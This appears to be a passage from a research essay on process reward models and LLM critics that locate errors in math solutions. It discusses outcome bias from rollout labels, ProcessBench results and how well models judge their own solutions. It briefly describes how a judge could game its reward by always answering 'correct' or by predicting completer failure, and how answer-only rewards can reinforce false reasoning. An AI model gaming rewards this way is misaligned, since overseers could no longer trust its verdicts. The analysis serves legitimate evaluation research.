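Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed before a piece of the solution and one of eight succeeds after it. Its hard label would be "correct" because one rollout still succeeds. With n = 4 and α = 1, the Best-of-n value falls from 0.996 to 0.414, so the sum is 0.125 − 0.582, or about −0.46, and the rule labels the piece "wrong". The rule can therefore catch an error that the completer only occasionally repairs. It still labels a sound step "wrong" if no rollout succeeds before or after it.

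The judge, StepWiser, reads the problem, the earlier pieces and the new piece, then writes an analysis and a verdict. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, it receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the rollout label and 0 otherwise. Xiong and colleagues balanced the positive and negative examples because 70.2% of the hard labels in the data for their 1.5B model were positive, so a judge could otherwise have earned a high reward by nearly always answering "correct".

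With 7B models and the progress-based labels, StepWiser reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 61.9, compared with 39.7 for a discriminative judge, which gives a verdict without written reasoning. Written reasoning may not explain all of this 22-point difference, because the discriminative judge was trained with supervised fine-tuning and StepWiser with reinforcement learning.

A model can learn to check steps from unreliable labels because careful checking still agrees with them more often than a fixed answer does. Suppose a balanced set of rollout labels matches step correctness 65% of the time, which is within the range that Xie and colleagues measured. A judge that assessed every step correctly would receive the reward 65% of the time, whereas one that always answered "correct" would receive it 50% of the time. But a judge could receive it more often by also predicting when the completer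 will fail on a sound step, so some incentive to learn outcome bias remains, though it is weaker than in a model that cannot check its work.

This may partly explain why StepWiser scores 8.5 points below R-PRM, which reached 70.4 with human labels and written reasoning, and 11.6 points below the consensus-filtered 7B PRM, which reached 73.5 without written reasoning. The base models and training data differ, so these gaps only roughly indicate what better labels could add.

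The contributions of labels and reasoning also overlap. Consensus filtering improved a 7B PRM by 33 points, and StepWiser's method improved on its baseline by 22. Together, these gains exceed the 43.6 points that separate QwQ-32B from the PRM trained on rollout labels. A model that reasons well can probably resist some bad labels, and a model trained on good labels needs written reasoning less, so we can't attribute a single percentage of the gap to outcome bias.

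Two other PRMs that write out their reasoning are less informative about the role of rollout labels. Feng and colleagues describe GenPRM (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) as combining estimates of relative progress with verification by running code. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list its 7B version at 74.3 on ProcessBench, but code execution may account for part of that score. According to Rahman and colleagues, ThinkPRM (Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) can match or exceed direct-scoring PRMs trained on many more step labels. This suggests that written reasoning helps PRMs make better use of labels, but not that it corrects a bias in them.

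### Solving problems and judging solutions

Reasoning models might be good at finding errors because they can solve the problems themselves. Feng and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the ProcessBench problems as well as judge the solutions. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for all 3,400 cases.

| Model | Problems solved | Correct judgements on solved problems | Correct judgements on unsolved problems |
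|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 59% | 73% | 31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74% | 78% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 82% | 69% |
| QwQ-32B | 78% | 83% | 72% |

All four models judge more accurately when they can solve the problem. But QwQ-32B leads Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by only 10 points on the problems each model solved, and by 41 points on the problems each failed to solve. The second lead is larger even though QwQ-32B fails on fewer problems, which are probably harder on average. QwQ-32B must often recognise an error without knowing how to reach the right answer.

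Part of the difference comes from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's tendency to accept solutions. On OlympiadBench, it accepts 95.9% of error-free solutions but locates only 25.3% of the errors. The problems it cannot solve are likely to have more flawed solutions, so this tendency would lower its accuracy on them even if its ability to judge a solution did not depend on solving the problem.

Difficulty could also affect both abilities without one causing the other. Within Omni-MATH, where difficulty varies less, QwQ-32B's accuracy is 78% on solved problems and 66% on unsolved ones. The association remains, but Omni-MATH problems still vary in difficulty.

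Feng and colleagues also gave each critic its own solution to the problem as a reference. This raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average F1 from 45.1 to 58.8. (The paper gives the second figure as 63.9, but this does not match the average of the model's four F1 scores.) The model gained 23 points on GSM8K but less than two on Omni-MATH, where its own solutions are more often wrong.

The same help did not improve the scores of the strongest reasoning models. QwQ-32B fell from 83.7 to 83.0, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 83.5 to 81.1. Feng and colleagues suggest that these models have already learned to judge reasoning through reinforcement learning. Or the models may already solve the problem during their analysis, in which case a second copy of their solution would add nothing.

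### Why training on answers can teach a model to find errors

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B became much better at finding errors than PRMs trained on rollout labels, even though they also learned from final answers.

Feng and colleagues observed this ability develop during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no instruction training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only its final answers. Its problem-solving accuracy and its ProcessBench F1 rose together. On GSM8K and MATH, F1 increased sharply within the first 80 training steps, often before the model became much better at solving the problems.

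That early rise may be only partly due to better mathematical judgement. A base model often fails to follow instructions or answer in the requested format, and reinforcement learning can correct this quickly. The slower gains on OlympiadBench are harder to explain this way. The experiment also followed only one model, so it does not show how general the pattern is.

The paradox may arise because the two kinds of training assign credit for a recovered error differently. Suppose a model mistakenly treats 481 as prime, notices that 481 = 13 × 37 and goes on to reach the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward makes the whole response more likely, including the check that exposed the mistake. When a completer makes the same recovery in a rollout, the label marks the false statement as correct, so the PRM learns to give an error a high score because the completer was able to fix it.

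A PRM trained on rollout labels also learns to judge a step by its chance of leading to the right answer. A reasoning model learns to solve problems and is only later prompted to find the first error, so it doesn't have to learn to judge steps this way.

Answer rewards can still reinforce bad reasoning, because a model that gets the right number from a false rule receives the full reward. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a limitation of such training, pointing to the many flawed solutions with right answers in ProcessBench. A model may also find errors well when prompted but still make them in its own solutions.

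### Whether critics only compare answers

Prompted critics could also have an outcome bias. A critic might solve the problem, compare its answer with the one in the solution, and look for an error only if they differ. It would then miss errors that leave the answer right, just as a PRM that predicts value does.

Such a critic could score well on ProcessBench. Suppose it had the right answer to every problem, accepted every solution that reached it, and found the exact error in all the others. It would miss the errors in all 521 flawed solutions with right answers, but its average F1 would still be 88.8, higher than o1-mini's. So the average alone doesn't show whether a critic checks the steps when the answer is right.

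The separate accuracies are more informative. The next table compares the highest share of errors this hypothetical critic could locate with the shares the reasoning models located.

| Source | Limit for a critic that accepts every right answer | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.6% | 88.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| MATH | 84.2% | 83.5% | 82.3% | 83.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 75.6% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
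| Omni-MATH | 65.9% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 71.1% |

All three models exceed the limit on both Olympiad-level sources, so they must have found some errors in solutions with right answers. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini located about 568 errors, but only 500 of the flawed solutions have wrong answers. It must therefore have located the error in at least 68 (26%) of the 259 flawed solutions with right answers. The corresponding minimum is 17% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15% for QwQ-32B.

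The true shares are probably much higher, because these minimums are exact only if the models found every error in the wrong-answer solutions. If o1-mini found 90% of those errors, it must have found about 46% of the errors in the right-answer solutions. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found 1.2% of the errors in these right-answer solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found 64.5%.

The critics may still have some outcome bias. Zhang and colleagues tested only PRMs on the 521 flawed solutions with right answers. The same breakdown for o1-mini or QwQ-32B would show how much their success depends on the final answer, and whether the best PRMs are less biased than the reasoning models that outperform them overall.

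Giving a critic the reference answer can bias its judgements. Rahman and colleagues found that their labelling model, when given the reference answer, marked flawed steps as correct if the solution's final answer was right and sound steps as incorrect if the final answer was wrong. They say this bias is why a PRM trained on those labels scored 66.4, slightly below the 67.5 of a PRM trained on majority votes made without the reference answer. But each vote combined 16 judgements. A PRM trained on single judgements made without the reference answer scored 63.9, so providing the answer may have improved the labels overall despite the bias.

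Comparing answers is unlikely to be the main reason the critics succeed, because most problems in *Hard2Verify* are open-ended and GPT-5 still finds first errors there with an F1 of 69.7. DeepSeek-R1 scores 38 points lower on *Hard2Verify* than on ProcessBench, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which cannot work out an answer in writing, drops by 41. Both scores probably fall mostly because the solutions are more difficult.

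Critics seem least reliable when they judge their own solutions to problems they rarely solve. In their abstract, Feng and colleagues report a precision below 10% for such self-judgments on difficult problems, so fewer than one in ten of the solutions a model accepts are correct. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and published detailed counts for some of the hardest competition problems. Adding up these counts gives the following totals.

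| | QwQ-32B (12 problems) | DeepSeek-R1 (14 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a right answer | 18 of 768 (2%) | 107 of 896 (12%) |
| Right solutions accepted | 6 of 18 (33%) | 37 of 107 (35%) |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 168 of 750 (22%) | 165 of 789 (21%) |
| Precision | 3% | 18% |

The 10% figure fits QwQ-32B but is too low for DeepSeek-R1, whose precision exceeds it on five of the 14 problems. Precision also depends heavily on what share of the solutions are right. Even a good judge would have low precision if only 2% of the solutions were right, because a few false acceptances would outnumber the true ones.

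Both models accept about a third of their own right solutions and a fifth of their wrong ones, so they can barely tell the two apart on these problems. They may solve the problem again, reach the same wrong answer and treat the agreement as confirmation, or they may miss the errors for the same reasons they made them. The counts classify a solution only by its final answer, so they don't measure whether either model would reject a right answer that rests on a false step.
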